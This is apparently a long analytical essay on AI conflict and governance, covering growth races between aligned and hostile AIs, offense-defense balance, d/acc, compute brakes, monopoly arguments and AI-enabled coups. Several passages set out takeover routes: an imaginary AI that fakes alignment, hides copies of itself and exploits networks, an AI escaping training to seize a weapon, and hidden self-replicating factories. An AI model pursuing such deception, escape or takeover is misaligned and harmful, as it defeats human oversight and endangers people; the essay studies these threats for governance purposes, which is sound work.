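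Finally, owners may not trust their AI enough to do what it advises. Wei Dai compares them to someone playing chess against a superhuman program, who may know he is losing ground but can't recover unless he lets his own program choose the moves. Christiano replies that owners can ask for something general, such as resources that remain under their control, and leave the planning to the AI. But that still requires a lot of trust, and a hostile AI pretending to be aligned would ask for the same trust.

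Suppose an aligned system warns its owner that a hostile AI is running in a nearby data center and recommends cutting the power. If each of the 9,990 aligned systems has a 1% chance per year of raising such an alarm by mistake, there would be about 100 false alarms a year, compared with perhaps ten real ones. Owners would be right to check each alarm before cutting the power, but checking takes time.

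### A rival that grows faster

How much that time matters depends on how fast each side grows. Suppose the aligned systems start with 99 units of resources and double them every year. A rival starts with 1 unit but doubles every six months, because it steals, skips safety tests and reinvests everything. After t years, the two sides are equal when

99 × 2^t = 2^(2t)

which means 2^t = 99, or t ≈ 6.6 years.

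| Year | Aligned systems | Rival | Rival's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 396 | 16 | 4% |
| 4 | 1,584 | 256 | 14% |
| 6 | 6,336 | 4,096 | 39% |
| 8 | 25,344 | 65,536 | 72% |

A larger majority delays the rival surprisingly little. If the rival starts with 0.1% instead of 1%, it catches up after ten years, which is only 3.3 years later.

Slowing the rival down helps much more. A rival that has to hide can't buy chips too quickly or use too much electricity in one place. If hiding lengthens its doubling time from six months to ten months, it needs 33 years to catch up, and if the doubling time is a year, it never catches up.

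The result also depends on how early the majority detects the rival. In year two, the majority has about 25 times the rival's resources and could probably overwhelm it. It could also copy the rival's methods and double every six months, which would hold the rival's share at 4%. The majority's lead halves with each year that owners spend checking a warning, and by year six it has only about one and a half times the rival's resources.

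The offense-defense balance can make the two sides dangerous to each other even when they are far from equal, which this reasoning leaves out. If an attack takes a tenth of the resources the other side puts into defense, a rival with a tenth of the majority's resources can win. The next table assumes a single battle in which each side uses all its resources and the ratio between attack and defense is the same whichever side attacks.

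| Cost of attack ÷ cost of defense | The majority can defeat the rival until | The rival can defeat the majority from |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Year 5.0 | Year 8.2 |
| 1 | Year 6.6 | Year 6.6 |
| 0.1 | Year 10.0 | Year 3.3 |
| 0.01 | Year 13.3 | The start |

When defense takes fewer resources than attack, neither side can defeat the other for about three years. When attack takes a tenth of the resources that defense does, either side can destroy the other between years 3.3 and 10, so whoever strikes first wins. In the last row, the rival doesn't need to grow.

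### Herd's argument that the first to attack wins

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that something like this could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. He expects the first general AIs to follow orders. Their owners might consider a pivotal act, a single large intervention that stops others from building dangerous AI, but would hesitate because it could fail or start a nuclear war. More and more people would then get systems that can improve themselves.

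Sooner or later, somebody would order their AI to hide, improve itself and take over. It could build factories that make more factories, underground or in space if necessary, and develop new weapons until one was good enough. Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and one round, so nobody can retaliate later. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if nobody attacked. He thinks the worst owners would expand first, because better people would be reluctant to turn large parts of the Earth or the Moon into arms factories.

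The world has survived a similar standoff with nuclear weapons, but only nine states have them. Suppose each owner of a general AI has a 0.1% chance per year of giving such an order. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is just under 1% with nine owners, but practically 100% with ten thousand.

One commenter sees a contradiction in the argument. If the first attacker can defeat everyone and keep them from building new AI, his attack is a pivotal act, so pivotal acts can't be that difficult. If he can't keep them from building new AI, he hasn't really won. Herd replies that an attack can succeed and still be difficult and bloody, so responsible owners might put it off until somebody worse acts.

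Another commenter points out that everyone else has general AI too, so if both sides can grow exponentially, the attacker's small start remains a disadvantage. This holds in the growth example if both sides grow at the same rate, but Herd replies that they won't, because only the attacker is willing to grow as fast as possible. He also argues that physics favors attack, since releasing a lot of energy is much easier than building something that can withstand a nuclear explosion. But he concedes that the real dynamics are complex and unknown.

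Others hope that deterrence would grow with the number of players, because an aggressor would face all the rest. This would work only if enough of the other players survived the first strike and knew who launched it. Another suggestion is that any very capable AI would warn its owner that fighting was likely to end in disaster, and propose a way to cooperate. Such advice might restrain an owner who had misjudged his chances, but not one who wanted the disaster. Herd found none of these answers sufficient, and hopes that governments will stop such systems from spreading.

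The weakest step in his argument may be the assumption that a factory that builds factories can stay hidden. Such a factory needs ore, energy and machine tools, and it has to buy them from someone until it can make everything itself. The more steps it needs, the more chances the other groups have to notice it.

### Can victory in one field be enough?

Defenders can combine several imperfect protections so that one stops attacks that another misses. If three independent layers each stop 90% of attacks, one attack in a thousand gets through. Barten and Martin recommend this approach, often called the Swiss cheese model because every layer has holes.

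One illustration is an imaginary logistics AI, LogiCore-7, which secretly wants to keep control of its network. It passes all its safety tests, so the first layer of defense fails. It then hides copies of itself in other systems and exploits weaknesses in warehouse controls. Security software detects unusual encrypted traffic, and a separate monitoring system detects that the AI is using too much computing power. A crisis center with its own AI tools connects the two warnings, and people isolate the servers in time.

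The defenders succeed because LogiCore-7 has to work inside networks that other people monitor. A group that trains an AI on its own chips and uses it to design a virus might avoid the first two layers. Barten and Martin state the general problem as a "single domain theorem." If an attacker can win in one field, and winning there is enough to take over, defenses in other fields are useless. The theorem is true almost by definition, so the question is whether such a field exists.

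Eli Tyre argues in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* that there is probably a technology that would let an attacker defeat a majority of aligned systems, because the attacker can search every field for the one that suits it best. The technology must favor either attack or the more intelligent side, and it must be cheap or easy to hide. Nuclear weapons strongly favor attack, but they require scarce uranium and a difficult manufacturing process, so governments have been able to limit their spread.

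A reader of Tyre's essay objected that Russia could attack Ukraine in any way it chose and still failed to defeat it. Tyre adds that German submarines did enormous damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but that winning at sea would not have won the war. He answers the reader that Russia's nuclear weapons would have been enough if Russia had wanted only to destroy Ukraine. He also suspects that history books contain few examples of overwhelming attack because nobody fights such one-sided wars for long.

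The answer also depends on whether the attacker wants to take over or only to destroy. Biological weapons come closest to being enough on their own. A group that wants mass death might achieve it with pathogens alone if people lacked clean air and protective equipment. But an AI that wanted to rule afterward would need its chips powered, repaired and eventually replaced. As long as people do that work, killing them would also shut down the AI.

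Hacking alone could cut off power, payments and communications, which might kill many people. But survivors could disconnect machines and repair them by hand unless the attacker also controlled enough weapons or robots to stop them. An army of robots would need large factories, which are hard to hide. Persuasion could give an AI powerful allies, but the AI would compete with other systems advising the same people. If every quick method failed, Tyre expects a hostile AI to build up wealth over months or years through better products and investments, and strike only when it has more resources than its opponents.

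Barten and Martin describe a much shorter route, in which an AI escapes during training, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. The AI uses persuasion and computer security as well as the weapon, so it isn't really winning in one field. The scenario is still worrying, because defenders would have only two or three chances to stop it. At present, winning in a single field is plausibly enough for a catastrophe but probably not for a lasting takeover.

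### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Most of these conclusions assume AI that is roughly as capable as a skilled human. At that level, numbers and resources matter a lot. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could be dangerous because they might come to outnumber people and control more resources. In the scenario with 9,990 aligned systems, the same reasoning favors the defenders. It would favor the attackers if those systems were working together and only appeared to be aligned.

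Superintelligence could make a numerical majority much less important. Tyre imagines two AIs that command fleets of drones, one with a "smartness" of 100 and the other with 150, and asks how many extra drones the first would need to compensate. To offset a majority of 99 to 1, each of the smarter side's drones would have to be worth 99 of the other side's. That seems unlikely in an air battle, where fuel and ammunition limit both sides. Such an advantage is easier to imagine in research, where one discovery can make a thousand ordinary laboratories irrelevant.

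Hiding would also become easier. A superintelligence might design a small, self-sufficient factory and robots that maintain its chips. It would then no longer need people, and biology alone could be enough for a takeover. Its plans might be too complicated to explain, so the owners of aligned systems would face Wei Dai's chess problem in nearly every important decision.

Layered defenses would probably not last either. In a comment on Barten and Martin's essay, Herd says their measures suit general AI but not a superintelligence that can invent new strategies. He expects them to add months to years of safety. Tyre adds that every new generation of AI may discover technologies that shift the balance between attack and defense again. Even if defense had the advantage when general AI first appeared, it might lose that advantage within months.

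The majority would also have superintelligence in this case, which could help it as much as it helped the attacker. Tyre thinks a large number of aligned systems could defeat even the most powerful system if three conditions held: the most powerful system was only slightly ahead of the second best, the aligned systems didn't conspire with each other, and no cheap or secret weapon favored attack or the smarter side. Each system would then have a reason to help punish aggressors, because it could expect to lose if it became an aggressor itself.

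But such a conflict might give people little warning. Tyre suggests that superintelligences could predict a series of weapons and countermeasures, as chess players predict moves, and build only those that matter at the end. People would then never see the early, unsuccessful attacks that in the past have given defenders time to adapt.

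## The policy case for speeding up defensive technology

If defenders can't count on learning from early, failed attacks, they need to build their protection in advance. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that society should speed up technologies that protect people, without giving more power to a central authority. He calls this policy d/acc, where "acc" means acceleration and the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential.

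Buterin thinks technology has done far more good than harm, but he doesn't expect the right technologies to arrive by themselves. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels improved so much because people deliberately worked on them for decades.

### What Buterin wants to build

| Field | Threat | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War and the collapse of supply chains | Satellite internet, ways to live without long supply chains |
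| Biological | Natural and deliberate epidemics | Air filters, germicidal light, cheap tests, vaccines that can be made locally |
| Cyber | Attacks where people easily agree who the attacker is | Security chips in phones, safer operating systems, cryptography |
| Information | Deception, where people may disagree about who the attacker is | Community Notes, prediction markets |

Community Notes is a system on the social network X that favors corrections approved by users across the political spectrum. In a second essay, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin connects the last three fields to AI. An AI that wanted to take over might hack people's computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust each other.

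Buterin prefers protection that people can run themselves, partly for political reasons. Switzerland gives its cantons and voters unusual power, and he thinks it has kept this system partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, people need a strong protector, who may then stay in charge permanently. The protector may also cause the danger, and one of his examples is the disputed possibility that government-funded research started the COVID-19 pandemic.

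Buterin also asked people on social media whether they would rather delay advanced AI by ten years or let one group monopolize it for that long. A majority chose the delay in all nine polls, whether the group was a company, a government or an international body. People who answer his polls are probably more suspicious of central power than most.

His policy doesn't rely on well-behaved AI systems to police the others, and he doubts that many competing systems would stay in balance. On Ethereum's network, the leading program's share fell from above 70% to under 45%, but only because the community worked to keep any single program from dominating. He expects the balance to be even less stable with superintelligence, because the strongest system could improve itself and pull ahead.

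### Three conditions for a useful tool

The policy works only if protective tools are ready before the threat, enough people use them, and they help defenders more than attackers. Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 in which all three conditions hold. Buildings already filter their air when the virus appears, and a software update lets people's pocket air testers detect it within a day or so of sequencing. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. These precautions and the filters end the outbreak in two months.

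Most tools meet some of these conditions better than others. An AI model that finds software flaws, such as GPT-6 Cyber, already exists, and an approved company can start using it quickly. It is ahead of the threat only if attackers don't yet have an equivalent. It does worst on the third condition, because attackers can use the same search to find where to break in.

Far-ultraviolet lamps best meet the third condition, because someone planning an epidemic gains almost nothing from a lamp in a school. But the stronger lamps Esvelt wants still need safety studies and would take years to install, so they might not be ready in time.

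Partial adoption also works differently in the two fields. During an epidemic, lamps protect even people who never go near one, because fewer of the people they meet are infected. On the internet, attackers can choose their targets, so when one company secures its network, they may just attack another that hasn't.

Suppose a security tool prevents 80% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed against its users, and half of all organizations use it. If attackers choose targets at random, successful attacks fall to 60% of their previous number. But if attackers get the tool too, and it lets them attempt more than 1.67 times as many attacks, the number of successful attacks rises above its original level. At 90% adoption, attempts would have to grow about 3.6-fold to cancel out the tool's protection. Organizations without the tool would be worse off if attempts increased at all.

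### Protection that moves the danger

The Course Correct uses the term "naive defensive acceleration" for the idea that safety mainly requires speeding up defensive technologies. In the story of the three invented countries, border walls made it safer for a neighbor to use contagious weapons. Defenses can also have less dramatic side effects. If a country makes it somewhat harder to seize half its territory, an invader may decide to take all of it. A country that stockpiles defensive equipment may also frighten a third country into arming. Missile defenses are a real example, since a state that can shoot down its rival's missiles has less to fear from striking first.

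Even technology that cleans indoor air could make an attack less risky for the attacker. A rich country with germicidal lamps in every building would have less to fear from a virus it released abroad.

This criticism is strongest for rival states, where either side might attack, and matters less for a lone terrorist, who is clearly the attacker. The Course Correct still supports careful work on defensive technology, but argues that people worried about catastrophes rely on it too much and neglect the political institutions that build alliances and investigate threats. Buterin concedes in *My techno-optimism* that some technologies are hard to classify and may play different roles at different times. He recommends tools that would be hard to turn into weapons, such as those that help people live without long supply chains.

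### Tools that leak

OpenAI tries to keep its security tools away from attackers by choosing who may use them. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* describes two tiers of its Daybreak program. Blue provides a general model with adapted safeguards, and Red provides a specialized security model with almost no safeguards. OpenAI says that thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces use the program. If each organization or workspace had a 0.1% chance per year of letting a thief or dishonest employee misuse its access, the chance of at least one misuse in a year would be 86%. OpenAI could close the account, but whoever misused it would still know about any flaws they had found.

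OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledges the same problem in biology. Buterin's answer is to favor tools that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying, and he wants many of them to be open source so that anyone can check and use them. That approach works well for an air filter but badly for a model that writes attack programs. OpenAI also calls its biology program "defensive acceleration," but it alone decides who counts as a defender, which is close to the central control that Buterin distrusts.

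### Who gets protected first

Rich institutions will probably get defensive AI first. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures cover AI in general, but security tools may well reach countries in the same order. Even in rich countries, the operators of critical infrastructure have long lacked the money, staff and time for good security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026).

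In late August 2026, more than 100 companies warned in an open letter of a "narrowing window" to prepare for AI attacks (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services*, 2026). A week later, OpenAI announced *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, a $1 billion commitment to organizations that protect essential services. Water and electricity providers come first, followed by state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The program starts in the United States, with plans to expand to partner countries (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*).

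The billion dollars consists of credits, access and training rather than cash, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. If 20,000 organizations shared it equally, each would get $50,000. That could pay for a lot of searching for flaws, but a small water company may have nobody to fix them. OpenAI is therefore also testing hands-on help for a first group of water systems and public bodies, in partnership with an American center that shares threat information among public organizations.

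OpenAI wants defenders to use the subsidized access within six months. After that, many may have to pay for access themselves or go without it. Separately, OpenAI has offered every verified government body Daybreak Blue at half price, though they pay the standard price for Red.

So far, the reported results are mostly OpenAI's own claims about how many people it reaches. Its count of 2,000 approved organizations covers users of the whole program, not attacks prevented. OpenAI also held a meeting with utilities that together serve more than half the American population, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that this figure only measures attendance. OpenAI's publication of the design for its Defense Factory may be more useful. The Defense Factory is a system of AI agents that finds flaws, confirms them and prepares tested repairs for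 people to review. Other defenders could adapt the design to speed up both searches and repairs.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in the subsidy. The credits may turn some recipients into paying customers, and OpenAI announced the subsidy the same day it released GPT-6 Astra, which it rates Critical for hacking.

### Money for biology and shared tools

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers selected developers free use of GPT-Rosalind, the company's model for life sciences research. The first users include Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders. OpenAI is also giving access to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which is working on medical countermeasures, and to CEPI, a coalition that wants vaccines within 100 days of a new threat. The announcement contains aims and hopeful statements from partners, but no total funding figure or measured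 results. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* also invites work on measures other than drugs and vaccines. These could include clean air, but free use of a model won't pay for installing lamps that disinfect air.

Governments have also funded some defenses, such as DARPA's contest for AI that repairs software. Other government contracts, such as a $200 million Defense Department pilot with OpenAI that R&D World mentions, are harder to classify because defense spending doesn't necessarily pay for protection in Buterin's sense.

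Some private money goes directly to the tools he recommends. Balvi, a fund that started from a 2021 windfall of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu, has supported research on far-ultraviolet light, air filtering in India and Sri Lanka, and cheap disease tests. It requires its projects to be open source. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $1 billion in March 2026, separately from the security credits and after an earlier commitment of $25 billion. But Fortune (2026) reports that the pledge also covers health research and AI's effects on jobs and mental health, so only part of it could count as funding for defense.

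Buterin sees funding as a lasting problem because open-source tools benefit many people who don't pay for them. He has promoted quadratic funding, which gives more matching money to projects with many small donors. In practice, it often rewarded popularity, and obscure programs that others depend on got nothing. In his newer scheme, "deep funding," jurors make simpler judgments, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models then estimate the remaining contributions, and the final result gives more weight to models whose estimates better match the jurors' judgments.

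### If defense comes too slowly

The objection that Buterin finds most compelling is that defensive technology may take too long to deploy. If general AI is three years away and superintelligence follows three years later, nobody will have improved the air in millions of buildings by then. People lived through decades of smog before they fixed it, but they might not survive a superintelligence long enough to learn from it. A superintelligence might also find a method of attack that nobody had prepared for, in which case defensive technology would at best provide more time.

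Buterin's first proposal in *d/acc* is to make people liable for the harm their AI causes. He would start with users, because they decide what the AI does. Since many users couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, he also considers liability for companies that develop AI or offer it as a service, and for the owners of any equipment an AI takes over to cause a catastrophe, which would give everyone a reason to secure their machines. But Buterin admits that liability wouldn't cover armies, which he thinks are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence.

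If liability isn't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. New industrial AI chips would contain a device that stops them unless three international bodies all sign a permit each week. At least one of the three would have no military ties. The permit would cover every such chip at once, so a government couldn't quietly exempt its army.

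The same design would let any one of the three bodies stop all the chips. If each had a 1% chance of wrongly failing to sign in a given week, the chips would stop by mistake for about a week and a half per year on average. Hospitals and defensive AI systems might depend on the chips by then.

### A brake on computing when training is cheap

Buterin criticizes rules based on the cost of training because they go out of date quickly. California's SB-1047 bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a leading model for a reported $6 million. He thinks a limit on hardware would last longer because AI depends heavily on computing power, especially for early versions of a new method.

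How well the brake works depends on how much computing it takes to train a general AI. The table assumes a developer with 100,000 H100 chips running at full speed and shows how long training takes if the brake leaves it with 10% or 1% of them.

| Compute needed | All chips | 10% of chips | 1% of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 58 days | 1.6 years | 16 years |
| 10^24 FLOP (central brain estimate) | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
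| 2 × 10^22 FLOP (Byrnes's guess) | 3 minutes | 33 minutes | 6 hours |

In the first row, a strong brake would stop the project for as long as Buterin wants. In the other rows, it would barely delay a developer that kept even 1% of its chips. Weekly permits wouldn't help much either. At 10^24 FLOP, about 1,700 H100s could finish training in the week between permits.

Small groups might escape the brake altogether. Buterin wants to exempt consumer hardware, because controlling it would require intrusive surveillance. If Byrnes is right about the compute needed, a hundred gaming cards could train a general AI in about four weeks. Industrial chips made before the scheme began would also lack the device.

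The brake could even weaken the defenders. Suppose again that each of the ten thousand groups has ten chips, so the aligned groups have 99,900 and the hostile groups have 100. If the brake stops 99% of the aligned groups' chips while the hostile groups use chips without the device, the aligned groups have 999 working chips left, and their advantage falls from 999:1 to about 10:1.

A brake would be more useful before anyone had found a method that needs little computing power, because it would leave researchers with less computing power for experiments. It could also help if the first version of the method were very inefficient. But Buterin calls both liability and the brake temporary, since he expects anything a supercomputer can do to be possible on a laptop about five years later.

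In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin writes that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence unless a world government can find and stop every small group working with its own graphics cards. He would rather people keep up with AI by merging with it, first through brain-computer interfaces and perhaps later by running human minds on computers. Merging would almost certainly take much longer than the one or two years that a slowdown in AI development could provide.

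## The argument that only a monopoly prevents catastrophe

Others share Buterin's fear that some small group will eventually build a superintelligence, but conclude that somebody must have the power to stop every such group. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. General AI becomes cheap to train, so thousands of groups can build it.
2. Sooner or later, one of them builds a dangerous system.
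3. Defenses, including everyone else's aligned AI, can't reliably stop that system from causing a catastrophe.
4. Only an actor able to prevent all others from building general AI can keep this from happening.
5. Therefore, the choice is between a monopoly and a catastrophe.

The writers most closely associated with this argument each hold a somewhat different version of it.

### Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Herd

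The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most general case in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Among billions of people, a few would have set one off. Bostrom thinks such a world could survive only with policing strong enough to stop people before they act, and with global governance that prevents any country from giving them refuge.

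His reasoning supports premises 2 to 4 for any technology that is cheap and destructive enough, and AI is only one candidate. He calls it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, and warns that the same powers could lead to lasting tyranny.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied similar reasoning to AI in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He expected that within two years of one developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. The first would therefore have to carry out what he called a pivotal act, an action that stops the others. He gave the example of destroying all the graphics processors in the world, to indicate how powerful the AI would have to be rather than as a literal plan. He thought nobody knew how to align such a system. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and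 Nate Soares call for an international ban on superintelligence.

Herd comes closest to the argument above, since he expects somebody to attack and win even if every AI obeys its owner. But he doesn't conclude that one actor must rule. He thinks people could survive for a while with a handful of superintelligences controlled by a few governments. He hopes these governments will declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with their AI, and share the benefits widely enough that others accept it.

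### Which premise carries the most weight

Premise 1 depends on a method that nobody has found, but the danger doesn't depend entirely on it. Yudkowsky's argument required only six developers, because he expected almost any superintelligence built with known methods to be misaligned. Cheap training matters more for the remedies than for the danger, because a government can inspect six companies but can't monitor training in ten thousand homes.

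If premise 1 is true, premise 2 is very hard to deny. With ten thousand owners, each one's chance of building a dangerous system would have to be about one in a million a year to keep the chance that any of them does so at 1%. Even careful people might not be that reliable, and some of the owners would be criminals.

The argument depends most on premise 3. If defenders can stop dangerous systems, the police can deal with the people who build them as they do with other criminals. Otherwise, somebody has to keep people from building such systems, and most of premise 4 follows. The evidence for premise 3 differs by field. Clean air might end an outbreak of any respiratory virus, but it wouldn't protect crops from mirror bacteria. In computer security, skilled companies fix their software quickly, but many of their customers install the fixes late.

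The argument also depends on what "reliably" means. Suppose ten dangerous systems attempt to cause a catastrophe every year. If defenses stop 90% of attempts, the chance of a catastrophe is 65% in the first year. If they stop 99.9%, the chance falls to 1% a year, or just under 10% per decade. Neither defense is reliable, but the second leaves time to improve it.

Premise 4 assumes that defenders must stop people from building the AI, although in some fields it might be enough to deny them something else they need, such as synthetic DNA. It also assumes that prevention requires a single actor, but several governments might do it together.

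### Ruling the world and preventing a takeover

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overrule all rivals. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), some people expect a developer to get one because, once AI does most AI research, the best system will also improve fastest, so even a small lead will grow. They think the leader could then develop weapons that disable its rivals' forces with little loss to itself, and use or threaten to use them to shut down every other AI program.

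Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In a definition that Amadori and colleagues quote, this agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and has "effective control over major features of its domain." A singleton could be a dictatorship or a democratic world government.

In principle, preventing others from taking over the world requires less power than ruling it. An agency that inspects data centers and closes illegal ones doesn't need to set taxes, choose governments or command armies. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear material in countries it has no power to govern.

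In practice, the difference depends largely on whether governments consent to inspections. If they do, prevention takes inspectors and local police. If they refuse, destroying their chips means overcoming their armies, which requires something close to a decisive strategic advantage. An actor with that much power could promise to use it only against AI projects, but nobody could enforce that promise.

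If training a general AI takes only a few chips, even prevention by consent would be very intrusive. Suppose a thousand groups a year secretly try it. If inspectors find 99% of them in time, ten still succeed every year. To find that many, inspectors might have to inspect nearly every building that contains several powerful computers. They would have to keep doing so indefinitely, because a published method can't be made secret again.

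### A treaty with monitored chips

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the most advanced graphics processors of 2024 (roughly the H100 class) without international monitoring.

The United States adopted a much looser control on chips in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule should keep companies from getting around export restrictions by using chips in other countries' data centers. The rule applies to companies headquartered in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, exporters need a license to send chips to a data center that will provide such a company with more than a certain amount of computing power, which The Vanguard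 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* puts at about 750 H100s.

The table shows how long training would take with the largest number of H100s allowed below each threshold, if the chips ran at full speed.

| Compute needed | 8 H100s (Yudkowsky and Soares) | 750 H100s (US rule) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | About 2,000 years | 21 years |
| 10^24 FLOP (central brain estimate) | 4 years | 15 days |
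| 2 × 10^22 FLOP (Byrnes's guess) | 29 days | 7 hours |

Both thresholds would block a training run like Grok 4's. Only the stricter one would seriously delay someone who needed 10^24 FLOP, and neither would help much if Byrnes is right. Yudkowsky and Soares also want to ban publishing research on more efficient AI methods. Such a ban might keep premise 1 from becoming true, but it would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a researcher can work out an idea on paper.

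### A multinational project

Several governments could instead build general AI together and forbid everyone else to build it. This would make abuse by any one member harder. Suppose there are seven members, any major action requires four votes, and each member has a 10% chance of wanting to use the AI to dominate the world. If the members decide independently, the chance that at least four want this is about 0.3%, compared with 10% if one government controls the AI alone. But allies often want the same things, and the technicians who run the system might be able to ignore the vote.

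A multinational project would mostly change who holds the monopoly, because it wouldn't stop outsiders from training their own systems, however cheap that became. Its members would still need inspections or force to stop them, though they could use their AI to look for hidden projects and develop defenses in the meantime.

### Control of physical bottlenecks

Of these options, control of DNA synthesis depends least on the cost of training. If an AI designs a virus, somebody still has to make the DNA, whether the AI cost a billion dollars to train or a thousand. If every supplier and every DNA-making machine rejected dangerous orders, the other nine thousand or so systems could exist without making it any easier to turn a design into a virus.

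The current American screening policy leaves out much of the private market. Controls like it also protect only against attacks that need the controlled material. Most computer attacks need no comparable material, since the attacker already has a computer and an internet connection. A hostile AI with its own factories could also make its own materials, though it would still have to obtain the first machines.

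### Surveillance of small developers

Bostrom describes the extreme version of surveillance as a thought experiment. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones, and AI examines the recordings for signs that somebody is making a forbidden weapon. Human officers review anything suspicious. He estimates that such a system could cost less than 1% of the world's economic output.

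The number of false alarms could be harder to accept than the price. If the AI wrongly flagged each of 8 billion people once every ten years, officers would have to review about 2.2 million cases a day. If only the owners of powerful computers were monitored, and there were ten million of them, the number would fall to about 2,700 a day. That is manageable, but attackers could use other people's machines.

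Surveillance can catch small training runs that chip controls miss, so it would work better than the other options if training became cheap. It is also the most dangerous option if the wrong people control it. Herd mentions a system run by cooperating AIs that uses encryption to protect people's privacy, but he doesn't know whether such a system is possible.

### Nonproliferation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction to keep any country from gaining a monopoly, and on nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states. They compare AI chips to weapons-grade uranium, which governments track closely. They also want developers to protect their model weights from theft and to build in safeguards against misuse.

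The comparison with uranium holds only while training needs many scarce chips. A group that can train its own system on gaming graphics cards doesn't need stolen weights, and it can leave out the safeguards. Encryption is a more worrying precedent. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that the United States treated strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s and restricted its export. Knowledge of it spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and the government had removed most of the restrictions by 2000. A cheap training method could spread the same way.

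Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that people will get around any single point of control, and recommends several layers. That seems right for now. Tracked chips, protected weights and DNA screening each stop some attackers, and together they could delay many more. But if training became cheap, chip tracking and weight protection would both fail, so they aren't independent protections against the problem in premise 1.

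### Critch on the intention to act alone

In his 2022 essay *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. A laboratory that intends to shut down its competitors by force gives them good reason to distrust it and race to get ahead. The plan also strains relations inside the laboratory, whose staff have to trust each other with the power to impose their will on everyone else.

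Critch objects to the idea that one laboratory must act alone to bring about a world in which nobody builds dangerous AI, but not to the goal itself. A developer whose AI was powerful enough for a pivotal act could instead show the public and governments what the AI can do, and let them regulate it.

People who favor a pivotal act can reply that governments may respond too slowly, or not at all, while the leading developer has only a few months before others catch up. That could happen, but rivals who learned of the plan could use those months to sabotage the laboratory or start a war, so acting alone might not be faster or safer.

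### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group of powerful people could use AI to seize power. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do their jobs, the group would not need their cooperation.

The group might be the leaders of a company or state who order AI systems to be loyal to them personally. A developer could also build secret loyalties into systems that the army and government then use. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. A monopoly makes this exclusive access permanent unless somebody divides control within it.

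Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend clear rules against using AI for a coup, independent checks for secret loyalties, and access to the strongest capabilities for several bodies that can watch each other. A monopolist could adopt all of these. For example, parliament, the courts and the army might each have a copy of the AI, and no single official could change its instructions. But these institutions would have to be strong enough to resist the monopolist before it gained its advantage, because afterward it might be able to ignore them.

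A defender of monopoly might reply that tyranny is better than extinction, because people can eventually overthrow a tyrant. This is less convincing if the tyrant's soldiers and police are machines, because the tyranny might then last as long as the machines kept working.

### A misaligned monopolist

The monopolist could also lose control of its own AI. Amadori and colleagues distinguish people who expect the first superintelligence to give its owner dominance from those who expect it to escape human control. Both groups predict similarly powerful AI and disagree mainly about whether it will obey. If it doesn't, a monopoly means that no other AI can oppose it.

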